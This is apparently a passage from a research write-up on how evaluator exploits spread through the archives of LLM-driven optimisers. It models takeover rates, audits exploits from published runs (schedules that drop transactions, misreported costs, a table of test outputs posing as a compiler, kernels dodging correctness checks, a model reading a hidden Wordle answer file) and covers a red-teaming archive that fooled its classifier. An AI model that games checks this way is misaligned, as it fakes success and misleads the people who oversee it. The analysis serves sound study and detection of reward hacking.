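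A model can also misread a true description of the order. OPRO's prompts for linear regression list solutions in descending order of value, and lower values are better, so the best solution comes last. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports that a model asked to rephrase such task descriptions often took "descending" to mean falling quality, and so treated the worse solutions as better. Explaining what the order meant solved the problem. Anyone who uses an optimiser to minimise a score could therefore create Promptbreeder's contradiction by accident.

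Other parts of the wording can matter too. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, ran OPRO on a small model, LLaMa-2-13b, with four versions of the instructions around the list. The best prompt from each run scored between 10.4% and 31.2% on GSM8K. A change in the heading could therefore alter a search's results for reasons unrelated to order.

A false heading used as a defence against exploits still leaves the exploit in the prompt, at the end of the list. It also misleads the model about good candidates as much as about flawed ones.

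### What displayed scores reveal

A score indicates which candidates to prefer, but it also gives the model information about the evaluator. The table compares five ways of showing the best valid scheduler and the exploit from the invented example.

| Display | Best valid scheduler | Exploit | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 62 | 94 | How much each change gained |
| Score rounded down to a multiple of 5 | 60 | 90 | Roughly how much each change gained |
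| Rank only | 2nd | 1st | Which scored higher, but not by how much |
| Several metrics | 62 points, 38 minutes, 100 jobs done | 94 points, 6 minutes, 4 jobs done | Which measurements affect the score |
| No score | – | – | Only what the order and choice of examples give away |

Even when scores are rounded, a model that knows the running times can still infer that each minute lowers the score by about one point. The four valid schedulers have rounded scores of 20, 45, 55 and 60, and adding each one's running time in minutes to its score gives 97, 97, 96 and 98.

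Showing ranks instead of scores hides this relationship and how far ahead the exploit is. That should make the exploit less attractive if the model responds to the size of the lead. But it also removes a warning, because the model can no longer see a score of 94, which is impossible for a scheduler that runs every job.

Showing several metrics can make an exploit obvious. A scheduler that finished four out of 100 jobs has clearly not done the task, even if the number of finished jobs doesn't affect the score. An operator can display many routine measurements, such as output size, without foreseeing the flaw or deciding how each should affect the score.

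More metrics can also make the search faster. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes a system that tells the model which changes to parts of a program affected which metrics. On ten datasets, it took a median of 31 out of 100 iterations to match the final score of AdaEvolve, an earlier system. Removing features one at a time showed that both the extra metrics and the links to particular changes contributed. With a flawed evaluator, such feedback could reveal the exploit. For example, it might show that adding the dropping rule cut the running time from 38 minutes to six. If the feedback also shows the 96 missing jobs, the model may avoid the rule rather than repeat it.

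Some prompts instruct the model to draw conclusions from the scores. A meta-prompt in *P3* (2025) lists past prompts with scores from 0 to 10, followed by an instruction to analyse the score trends and summarise the rules that make a prompt effective. If the evaluator rewards dropping jobs, an accurate summary will include that among the rules.

Hiding the scores removes that evidence, but it has had mixed results. It made the search worse in OPRO and for GPT-4 in EvoLLM. Another of Promptbreeder's methods lists prompts in random order without scores, because in preliminary experiments the model did not seem to understand the scores and copied entries instead. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) questions whether these optimisers need to reason from measured performance at all. If they don't, an operator could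 hide the scores without making the search much worse.

Even then, the choice of examples reveals something about what the evaluator rewards. Once the exploit spreads, an archive that keeps the highest scorers will fill the prompt with schedulers that drop jobs.

### Position effects in newer models

The experiments on the order of examples in an optimiser's prompt date from 2023 and 2024, and no later study appears to have repeated them with current models. Research from 2025 and 2026 has instead tested the effects of position in other tasks, mainly finding facts in a long text and choosing from a list.

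Recency bias still appears when models look up information in their prompt. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) gave models about 80,000 tokens of records, such as flight listings, and moved the record containing the answer between eight positions. Models did better when that record came later. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large.

The effect of position also depends on the length of the prompt. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) tested six models with inputs that filled different shares of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. When the input filled no more than half the window, models did best with information at the beginning or end and worst with information in the middle. The advantage of the end, called recency bias, grew up to the halfway point and then levelled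 off. Beyond that point, the advantage of the beginning faded, so models did better with information the closer it was to the end.

AlphaEvolve's cloud service can handle 200,000 tokens of context, which would fill a fifth of a million-token window. These results suggest that at this level, both the beginning and the end of the context have an advantage. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the end usually has the larger advantage in large models, but reports a case in which the beginning did.

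Other tasks show the opposite bias. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) gave models 50 short factual sentences and examined which ones they used in their answers. All the models, including those trained for reasoning, used earlier sentences more than later ones. Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed the pattern by only about 5%, so the natural order of the information was not the main cause.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models strongly favoured options near the front when they chose from as many as 160. The pattern was similar when the numbers attached to the options were reversed, so the models were responding mainly to position, not to the labels. If a model behaved this way with a long archive list, a top-scoring exploit would have more influence when the list was sorted best first.

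Long lists can also make it harder for models to judge later items. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models rated how relevant passages were to a query. They could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones fairly consistently throughout a prompt with 30 passages, but barely could towards the end of one with 90.

With short lists, position sometimes hardly matters. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that gemma4-31b, a recent open model, changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items when researchers rotated the order of three to five options. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a model ranked five responses at a time. A response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if there were no bias. For models like these, the 9% to 36% range in the last column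 of the scheduler table would greatly overstate the effect of position.

Position therefore still affects many models, but the direction and strength of the effect depend on the model, the task and the length of the prompt. These tests also don't measure copying, since a model may find the last program in a prompt most easily and still take ideas from the first. There is more direct evidence that models draw on the examples themselves. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) measured how different parts of an optimiser's prompt affected the code that the model wrote, and found that the example code and its accompanying strategy instruction had the most influence.

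An operator could directly measure how an example's position affects copying. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses a suitable design for text classification, presenting the same 25 labelled examples in ascending, descending and random order so that any consistent change in the answers comes from the order. For an optimiser, the operator could give each example a different arbitrary detail, like the 61-second time limit, and count how often each detail appears in new programs to measure the influence of each position. Repeating the test without scores would show how much the scores add to that influence.

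## How fast one exploit can take over: a worked model

*Takeover* is the spread of one feature from a single candidate to all or nearly all of the archive. A small model illustrates how quickly an exploit could take over. Its list and batch sizes come from OPRO, but its copying rate is an assumption, and real copying may be faster or slower.

### From one copy to twenty

At each step, the prompt shows the K highest-scoring candidates so far, and the LLM writes B new ones. m of these K candidates contain the exploit. We assume that every candidate with the exploit outscores every candidate without it. We also assume that each new candidate contains the exploit with probability c·m/K, where m/K is the share of examples in the prompt that contain it and c is the probability when all K do.

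On average, a step then produces B·c·m/K new candidates with the exploit. Each one enters the list and pushes out an honest candidate, so m becomes

m + Bcm/K = m × (1 + Bc/K)

The number of copies grows by the same factor, 1 + Bc/K, at every step, so an exploit that starts with one copy fills the list after about ln K / ln(1 + Bc/K) steps.

OPRO lists 20 instructions (K = 20) and writes eight new ones per step (B = 8). Assuming c = 0.8, the growth factor is 1.32. The formula gives 10.8 steps, so the exploit fills the list after 11 steps, or 88 evaluations.

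| Step | Flawed entries in the list of 20 | Flawed candidates expected in the next batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 20 | 6.4 |

The exploit takes more than eight steps to fill half the list and fewer than three more to fill the rest. An operator who looked at step 4 would find only three flawed entries. OPRO's successful runs had a similar delay before the whole batch improved.

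After step 11, a fifth of the new candidates are still honest, but they score too low to enter the list. An archive can therefore consist entirely of exploits while the LLM keeps writing honest candidates.

Batch size has only a modest effect on how many evaluations takeover needs. Copies of the exploit fill the list after 77 evaluations if the LLM writes one candidate at a time, and after 112 if it writes 16 at a time, because larger batches give it fewer chances to see the latest copies. List length matters more. With 40 entries and batches of eight, takeover needs 25 steps, or 200 evaluations.

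The copying rate probably depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the LLM's replies are. Yang and colleagues tested OPRO at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 1 as the default. At 1.5 and 2, the LLM more often ignored the earlier instructions, which would lower c in this model. The search also improved less steadily at those temperatures, so raising the temperature to slow an exploit would also slow good ideas.

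### Rediscovering and inheriting

Suppose an LLM shown only the task description writes the exploit once in 1,000 attempts. In 88 independent attempts, it would produce 0.088 exploits on average, and 92% of batches of that size would contain none. Producing 20 copies of the exploit would take about 20,000 attempts.

This comparison favoured the archive search, because the model began with one copy of the exploit already in the list. If the archive search also finds the exploit once in 1,000 candidates, the first copy takes 1,000 evaluations on average, and the remaining 19 take only 88 more.

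In independent sampling, the LLM has to rediscover the exploit each time, so the number of samples that contain it indicates how readily the LLM writes it. In an archive search, every later copy can come from one discovery, so twenty entries that contain the exploit may show only that the LLM found it once and the search preserved it.

An exploit can still get the top score when samples are drawn independently. Wahi notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit by taking the best of many samples depends on its base probability and the number of samples. If each sample has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing the exploit, at least one of 8,000 samples would almost certainly contain it. The exploit would then score highest, even though only about eight samples would contain it.

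*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that resembles this contrast. The study analysed 600 runs of 200 steps each, covering five tasks and three optimisers, including OpenEvolve. In one task, programs had to schedule 300 transactions, but the evaluator also accepted a program that scheduled only three. That exploit scored 21,277, while programs that scheduled all 300 levelled off near 4,400.

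Three of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program. Three discoveries in about 24,000 candidates would be a rate of one in 8,000, or an average of 0.025 exploits per run. In the worst run, over 60 programs, more than a third of the candidates, scored at the exploit's level.

Independent rediscovery at the average rate cannot explain that many. But the rate may have been higher in that run if the search had already reached programs that needed only a small change to use the exploit. The count also does not distinguish imitation from inheritance.

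These runs used GPT-5 mini. Oved and colleagues found no exploit among the 118 winning programs they checked from runs of the same task with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chance of first finding an exploit can therefore differ between LLMs, even when the evaluator has the same flaw.

Counting evaluations also understates the compute used by an archive-based search, because its prompts are longer. Oved and colleagues found that each candidate used about 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. The tokens used for 88 archive-based candidates would be enough for about 500 independent ones, which would contain half an exploit on average. This narrows the gap, but the archive-based search's 20 copies are still 40 times as many.

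Inheritance also helps a search accumulate good ideas. In OPRO's tests on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues had the LLM write 50 instructions at once, so it saw no results along the way. None beat the starting instruction's training accuracy of 64.4%, whereas the step-by-step search reached 78.2% with fewer than 50 candidates.

The advantage of archive-based search depends on the task. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed the exploits they found, archive-based search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three all involved a geometry problem where repeated edits to a good program kept improving it. An archive may therefore add little to the best exploit-free score on some tasks and still multiply copies of an exploit once the search has found one.

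### Takeover time in classical evolutionary algorithms

Genetic algorithms evolve a population of solutions by copying, combining and randomly changing them. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) calculates how quickly the best solution spreads through selection alone, when copies are exact and no new solutions appear. The *takeover time* is the number of generations it takes to go from one copy of the best solution to n − 1 copies in a population of n.

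In tournament selection, the algorithm draws s individuals at random and copies the best of them, repeating this until it has filled the next generation. A copy of an inferior individual results only if all s are inferior. If Q is the inferior share of the population, the next generation's share is therefore Q^s. It begins at 1 − 1/n and takeover is complete when it falls to 1/n, which gives approximately

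t* = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

With 20 individuals and tournaments of two, takeover takes about six generations. Tournaments of four halve that. With 1,000 individuals and tournaments of two, it takes about 13 generations. The number of generations rises slowly with population size because the exploit spreads nearly exponentially, though each generation involves more individuals.

The closest classical match to OPRO's ranked list is Genitor, an algorithm that creates one individual at a time and replaces the worst. Goldberg and Deb found that the best individual's share in Genitor grows exponentially until its copies fill the population. At first, each new individual multiplies this share by 1 + c₀/n, where n is the population size. The value of c₀ ranges from 1 for no preference among parents to 2 for a strong preference for high ranks. In the exploit model, each new candidate multiplies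 the exploit's share by 1 + c/K, so the copying rate c corresponds to c₀.

For a population of 20, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover after about 59 new individuals with c₀ = 1 and 29 with c₀ = 2. Putting c = 0.8 into the same formula gives 74. The exploit spreads more slowly because the LLM leaves it out a fifth of the time even when every example has it, whereas Genitor's copies are perfect in this analysis.

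In-context imitation can still add to the effect of selection, because it lets an exploit spread to candidates whose parents don't have it. A second calculation illustrates this for systems that edit a parent. The optimiser draws a parent and four other examples at random from a list of 20, and again writes eight candidates per step. If the parent has the exploit, the child keeps it 80% of the time. If not, each example that has the exploit has a 10% chance of passing it on. Both percentages are assumptions.

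| How the exploit can spread | Steps to fill the list |
|---|---|
| From the parent only | 11 |
| From the other examples only, with a clean parent every time | 22 |
| Both ways | 9 |

With these numbers, imitation speeds up the takeover only slightly when flawed parents are already spreading the exploit. But it also produces a takeover when every parent is clean, which parent selection alone could not do.

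The design of *Vesper*, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), takes into account the parent route, by which one exploit with an inflated score can spread through the whole population if it dominates the choice of parents. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that selection makes it hard to tell whether candidates converge because of the scores or because of the LLM's own tendencies.

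An LLM can also favour an exploit more strongly than Genitor's ranking can. In the formula from Yu and colleagues, one flawed scheduler among four gave a 78% chance that the next one would drop jobs. That is about three times its share of the examples, so c is 3.1, above Genitor's maximum of 2. The value of c can stay this high only while the exploit makes up less than about a third of the examples, because the probability c·m/K cannot exceed 1.

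### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption of the base model and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Steps | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 88 |
| The last position has twice the influence of any other | 9 | 72 |
| Each position has 70% of the influence of the next | 5 | 40 |
| Half of the new flawed candidates score too low to enter the list | 21 | 168 |
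| A quarter of the new flawed candidates are exact duplicates, which the optimiser removes | 14 | 112 |

Extra weight on the last position matters most at the start, when the exploit has only one entry but that entry is in the last position. The 70% figure comes from the earlier illustration of recency bias.

In the base model, flawed candidates fill the list as quickly with a one-point lead as with a 32-point lead, as long as every flawed candidate outscores every honest one. The takeover slows only when the lead is so small that some flawed candidates fall below the list's cut-off, or when the LLM gives less weight to an exploit with a smaller displayed lead.

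The size of the lead matters more when the optimiser chooses candidates in proportion to their scores. Goldberg and Deb show that under this rule the ratio of better to worse candidates is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their scores. In a population of 20, one exploit scoring 94 among honest schedulers scoring 62 would take about 14 generations to reach 19 copies. An exploit scoring 65 would take about 125. How FunSearch samples programs also depends on score differences, while ShinkaEvolve's ranking rule does not.

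An exploit's lead over genuine programs is sometimes small. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud regions cheaply, Oved and colleagues found a program that misreported its own costs. It was the best result from 40 runs of one optimiser, but removing it lowered that optimiser's best score by only about 3%. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a larger gap on the same task with a different exploit. Genuine programs scored up to about 0.01, while programs that found the evaluator's own functions and used them to test solutions typically scored above 0.015.

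Removing exact duplicates slows takeover but does not stop it, because the LLM can change a detail and keep the exploit. In OPRO, a paraphrase counts as a new instruction, and a scheduler that drops jobs after 61 seconds is a different program from one that drops them after 60. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so a duplicate filter would have kept them all. The filter would remove more at low sampling temperatures, where Yang and colleagues found that the LLM often got stuck on the same instruction for tens of steps.

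Chance matters most while there is only one copy. In the base model, that copy always stays in the list, but a batch of eight has a 72% chance of containing no new copies. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* adds up the expected waiting time for each additional copy. Applying this method to the exploit model, with one candidate written at a time, gives an average of 89 evaluations to fill the list, including 25 to get the second copy. The standard deviation is about 30 evaluations, so two runs with the same evaluator and LLM could differ widely.

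If the archive can delete its best candidate, the exploit may disappear before it spreads. Rudolph analysed a rule in which the better of two randomly drawn individuals replaces another chosen at random. The best individual died out in nearly half of runs, even though copying was perfect. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies the same kind of random loss and spread under several common selection rules.

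Random deletion would eventually eliminate an exploit that the LLM copies imperfectly. Suppose that each new candidate replaces a random entry in the list, whatever their scores. An entry then lasts for K replacements on average and passes on its exploit with probability c/K each time, so it leaves an average of c copies before it disappears. With c = 0.8, that is less than one copy per flawed entry, and the exploit dies out. Without selection, imitation can sustain the exploit only if c is above 1. In the base model, a c of 0.8 is enough because the ranked list never deletes a flawed entry while an honest one remains.

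An admission check that misses some exploits would reduce the number of new copies, but a single miss could still start the growth.

### Where the model fails

The copying probability may not rise in proportion to the number of flawed examples. An LLM might treat one odd program as an outlier and copy it only after seeing several like it. If the probability is 0.8 × (m/K)² instead of 0.8 × m/K, takeover takes a little over 60 steps. A single high-scoring example might instead be enough to prompt copying, with further copies adding less. If the probability is 0.8 × √(m/K), takeover takes only six steps. All three formulas give the same copying rate once flawed examples fill the list, so measuring the rate only after a takeover could not distinguish them.

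An honest candidate may also outscore an exploit that raises the score only a little. This cannot happen in the invented scheduler task, where honest programs can score at most 62. In two of the Cloudcast runs that Oved and colleagues checked, the highest-scoring program sent no data, yet programs from other runs outscored both. If all the runs had shared an archive, those programs could have pushed these exploits down the list.

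Classical theory has a similar exception. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses a problem with two separate groups of good solutions. Descendants of the best individual take over a population of size μ in time proportional to μ log μ, unless an equally good or better solution appears in the other group. These descendants need not be identical to the best individual, so the result is also relevant to near-duplicates.

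The model has only one list. Islands, or limits on how many slots similar candidates can fill, would contain or slow the growth. The model also tracks only one exploit, but Poudel and colleagues encountered two structurally different ones in their work on cache policies. They discarded the program from iteration 1,264 because of the second exploit and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

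When one prompt contains two exploits, the LLM can combine them in a candidate that outscores both. An improved version of an exploit can also replace the original. In the scheduler example, programs that drop every job at the start score 100 and would push the 94-point programs out of the list. An operator who counted only schedulers with the one-minute rule would see the count fall from 20 to zero, although every program in the archive would still exploit the evaluator.

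## Measured cases of exploits filling an archive

A high score may be genuine, so counting the exploits in a real archive requires checking what each program does. Oved and colleagues made the most detailed count by re-running winning programs from their 600 searches.

### An audit of 600 searches

Oved and colleagues found the exploits while comparing the cost of different search methods. Three of their five tasks concern computer systems: transaction scheduling, Cloudcast (data transfer), and PRISM (running language models on shared servers). The other two are geometry problems, packing circles into a square and placing points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem).

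Besides OpenEvolve, the tests covered AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs, and EvoX, which evolves its own rule for selecting past programs. Each method had 40 separate runs per task, or 8,000 candidates. The prompts to GPT-5 mini contained the program to edit and part of the archive, so an exploit could spread by inheritance, imitation or both.

For comparison, the same model also wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, with no archive.

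In the transaction scheduling task described in *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a program receives three workloads of 100 transactions each and has to put them in an order that finishes quickly. Its score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedules take. The evaluator checks that no transaction appears twice in the returned list, but not that all 100 are there. The exploit returns just one transaction per workload, which gives a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277, while the best complete schedule had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386.

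OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version of the exploit. It completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, for a score of 4,973. That is 13% above the score of the best complete schedule, so the score alone would hardly have raised suspicion.

To find such programs, Oved and colleagues went through each run in order, tracking the best program that had passed their own check. They re-ran a candidate only if its score beat that program's, so each run needed about six re-runs instead of 200. The PRISM task needed none because its logs already recorded how many requests each program served.

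| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM | Serving only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

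The evaluators for the two geometry tasks validate the output itself. Heilbronn's, for example, rejects any answer that leaves a point outside the triangle. Exploits were by far the most common on PRISM, where they appeared in 18% of runs. Oved and colleagues filtered exploits out of their comparison. Without the filter, the best program from many runs would have been an exploit under all three methods.

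The table counts only the best program of each run, so it misses any exploit that a legitimate program outscored. It also does not show how far an exploit spread within a run.

In transaction scheduling, the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive in all three affected runs, with 69 copies at the top in the worst one. Oved and colleagues dropped those runs from the audited comparison. The search can find the exploit early. AdaEvolve's results on this task peaked at about step 40, which left most of the run for copies to accumulate.

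AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling at equal cost before the audit, and 1.02 times afterwards. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

The exploit also distorted the average scores. AdaEvolve had the highest average, 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. Two of its 40 runs ended with the one-transaction exploit. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below the averages for EvoX and OpenEvolve.

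The independent samples allow a rough comparison of search with and without an archive. A ratio of 5.06 implies that the best sample scored about 4,200, so none seems to have contained the exploit. But at the estimated rate of one discovery per 8,000 candidates, there is a 37% chance that 8,000 samples would not include the exploit. The data therefore do not show that an archive makes the first discovery of the exploit more likely.

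Oved and colleagues attribute the dozens of copies in the worst run to selection. Their comparison with independent samples cannot test that explanation, because those samples had no parent, no archive examples and no scores, and any of these differences could account for the result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's winning programs contained no transaction-scheduling exploit, but this is also only weak evidence that it is less prone to the exploit than GPT-5 mini. If both models were equally prone to it, all three affected runs would still be GPT-5 mini's about one time in eight. Gemini did produce exploits on another problem, Cloudcast, where three of its winning programs misreported their price.

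Most studies would have missed the one-transaction exploit because, as Oved and colleagues note, researchers usually run a method once, or at most three times. The exploit appeared in two of 40 AdaEvolve runs, so a single run had a 5% chance of showing it and three runs had a 15% chance. Finding no exploits in a few runs is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

### A red-teaming archive that fooled its classifier

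*Rainbow Teaming* uses a MAP-Elites archive to automate red teaming, which here means searching for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, describes an early failure in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026).

The first version used a classifier as its evaluator and scored each prompt by the probability the classifier assigned to the target model's answer being unsafe. The search found prompts that broke the target model's safeguards, but it also found prompts so unusual that the classifier called harmless answers unsafe. Samvelyan says these "filled our archive with ineffective prompts", but does not say what share of the archive they made up or how quickly they spread.

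The design of the published system suggests how the exploits could have spread. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the archive as a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of its 100 cells. At each step, the program picks a stored prompt at random as the parent and chooses a different cell as the destination. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the new category and style. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's. Otherwise, the new prompt competes with the one already in the destination cell.

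The rewriting model is given one parent and no score. Its instructions include fixed worked examples that do not come from the archive. If the early version worked the same way, the exploit filled the archive without any scored archive examples in the prompt. Odd wording could survive a rewrite, and the classifier would then give the child its cell.

The grid would not have stopped the exploit from spreading either. Each rewritten prompt goes into a different cell from its parent's, so one lineage can eventually reach all 100 cells.

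Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the classifier with a judge, a language model that compares the target's answers to two prompts and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the majority decides. They preferred this because language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and because a fixed scale has a maximum, so once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher. With the classifier, a flawed prompt that scored 0.99 would have kept its cell against almost any real attack. In a direct comparison, its harmless answer should lose to a harmful one.

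Samvelyan says the judge was harder to exploit in this way. The paper's main results are consistent with this, but they do not measure the effect of switching evaluators. After 2,000 steps, GPT-4, which was not used in the search, rated about 92% of the stored prompts as successful against each of two Llama models.

*Rainbow Teaming* also includes a version that writes each prompt from scratch, without using past prompts. This version found fewer successful attacks than the full system. Running it with the old classifier would have shown how often the model wrote prompts that fooled the classifier without an archive.

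In *ACES* (2023), a similar archive filled with mislabelled programming puzzles. Each cell represents a combination of programming skills. One language model writes a puzzle for a requested combination, and a second model labels the skills that the puzzle needs, which determines its cell. In early experiments, the first model wrote simple puzzles but listed the requested skills in their descriptions anyway. According to Dharna and colleagues, the labelling model repeated those lists, and most cells filled with puzzles that did not belong there. They say this happened in a test that started from only three puzzles, whereas *ACES* mentions only preliminary experiments.

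The system now creates the description separately, so the labelling model no longer receives the first model's claims. Dividing the archive by skill had not protected it, because the exploit targeted the labels that determine each puzzle's cell.

Unlike *Rainbow Teaming*, *ACES* puts scored archive examples in the prompt. It shows past puzzles with difficulty scores from 0 to 100 and asks for a new puzzle that scores between 90 and 100. But the request also names the skills the puzzle should have, which could lead the model to claim them falsely even if every example is labelled correctly. The paper's account is therefore not enough to tell whether the false labels spread by copying.

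### Longer searches without archive examples

Some evidence that exploits accumulate comes from searches in which the model sees little or nothing of the wider archive. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues that they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026), measured how results change as a search gets longer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) and ten algorithm problems, with 100 steps per search.

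The kernel search used a public score that measured how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers also built the kernel into a full training job to test whether training ran faster. They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but training speed did not, or if the training test failed. By this definition, 73.8% of kernel results and 46.8% of algorithm results were reward hacking.

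On the kernels, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study's abstract calls this figure the percentage of reward hacking, while the results section describes it as the gap between the share of tasks that improved publicly and the share that improved in the realistic test. These can differ. For example, if 70% of tasks improve publicly, 40% improve in the realistic test, and 5% improve only in the realistic test, the gap is 30 points but 35% of tasks improve only publicly.

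Under either definition, the figure probably includes results that are not exploits. A kernel can really be faster but take up too little of the training time to matter. Some of the rise may also come from tasks that had no public improvement at step 10 and so could not be counted then. But the study describes real exploits, such as kernels that disable gradients, which a model needs in order to learn.

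The main SpecBench experiments used a tree search called AIDE, which stored its candidates in a tree and wrote five drafts each time it expanded a branch. This tree is an archive in the sense that it stores scored candidates. However, AIDE shows the model only the path from the starting code to the best candidate so far, and the study describes no prompt that includes scored examples from other branches. Inheritance along that path, together with selection, could explain the growth over 100 steps.

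*SpecBench* reports a run in which AIDE was used to write a C compiler and selected an exploit over a genuine compiler. At one point the agent had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote the exploit, a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

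The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests appeared even without selection. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with a method that keeps the best candidate so far and one that keeps refining the latest candidate. With Claude Code as the agent, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three methods. Most of these failures were not deliberate exploits. In a typical case, a database program handled each feature correctly on its own but failed when a query combined them.

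In one variant of the earlier study, the program showed the model the search's past candidates, with their code changes and scores, and asked whether the search was exploiting the evaluation. Doing this after every new best score cut reward hacking on the kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. These results don't measure copying from the history, because the request to look for exploits could have changed them by itself.

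### Kernel searches that reuse past solutions

Some of the best-known exploits in program search involve GPU kernels. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves CUDA kernels and reuses earlier ones from an archive. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. Robert Lange and his co-authors released the kernels with their technical report and described them as a verified dataset.

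Outside analysts then failed to reproduce the claimed speed-ups. The company responded that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check in "a number of cases", according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The quoted statement does not specify how many cases there were or whether those kernels descended from one discovery, so the incident shows that exploits entered an archive, but not that one exploit took it over.

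A model may well rediscover kernel exploits independently, because some are easy to write. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel tasks, lists several common ones. One is a kernel that does nothing and passes because the evaluator reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer. Other programs call an existing library instead of doing the work themselves, or include a new kernel but never run it. If a model often writes such programs without seeing an example, they can fill an archive without any copying.

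Exploits can also come from training. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels through reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. The researchers found that models could trick the evaluator, for instance by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and added strict checks to stop this. When training rewards an exploit, the model can learn it and may then write it again with no earlier program in the prompt. An exploit from a model trained this way is therefore poor evidence about the effect of archive examples.

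### The missing comparison

Neither these studies nor Poudel and colleagues' search for cache policies compared the model's replies to prompts that differed only in whether the archive examples included exploits. The studies show that exploits can fill an archive, but not how much of this is caused by the examples in the prompt.

The nearest evidence comes from games. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, and hid the answer in a file system the models could access. A program recorded a hack whenever a model read the hidden file. Each model played ten games in a row with the earlier games kept in its context, and the researchers repeated this 20 times per model.

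GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the file. Once a model had read it, it almost always read it again in later games. Two other models never read it in this test. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the pattern does not prove that the earlier hack caused the later ones. If a model hacked every game in half of the sequences and none in the other half, it would always hack again after the first time, even if the record of earlier games had no effect.

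Earlier hacks may well have affected later games, since a model that finds the file learns where to look. This differs from copying a high-scoring example because the record in Wordle contains a fact the model needs. The researchers could measure the effect by inserting the record of a hacked game into a random half of the sequences and the record of an honest game into the rest.

The same approach would work for an optimiser, and transaction scheduling is a good task for it. A short script can detect the exploit by counting the transactions in each schedule, and the count can be kept out of the score. The experiment could start from 50 points in recorded runs where the archive held both exploits and good legitimate programs. At each point, the operator would build four versions of the prompt.

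| Version | Parent | Archive examples | Displayed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Honest | All honest | True |
| Flawed examples | Honest | Some contain the exploit | True |
| Lowered score | Honest | Some contain the exploit | Exploits shown with a score of 4,300 |
| Flawed parent | Contains the exploit | All honest | True |

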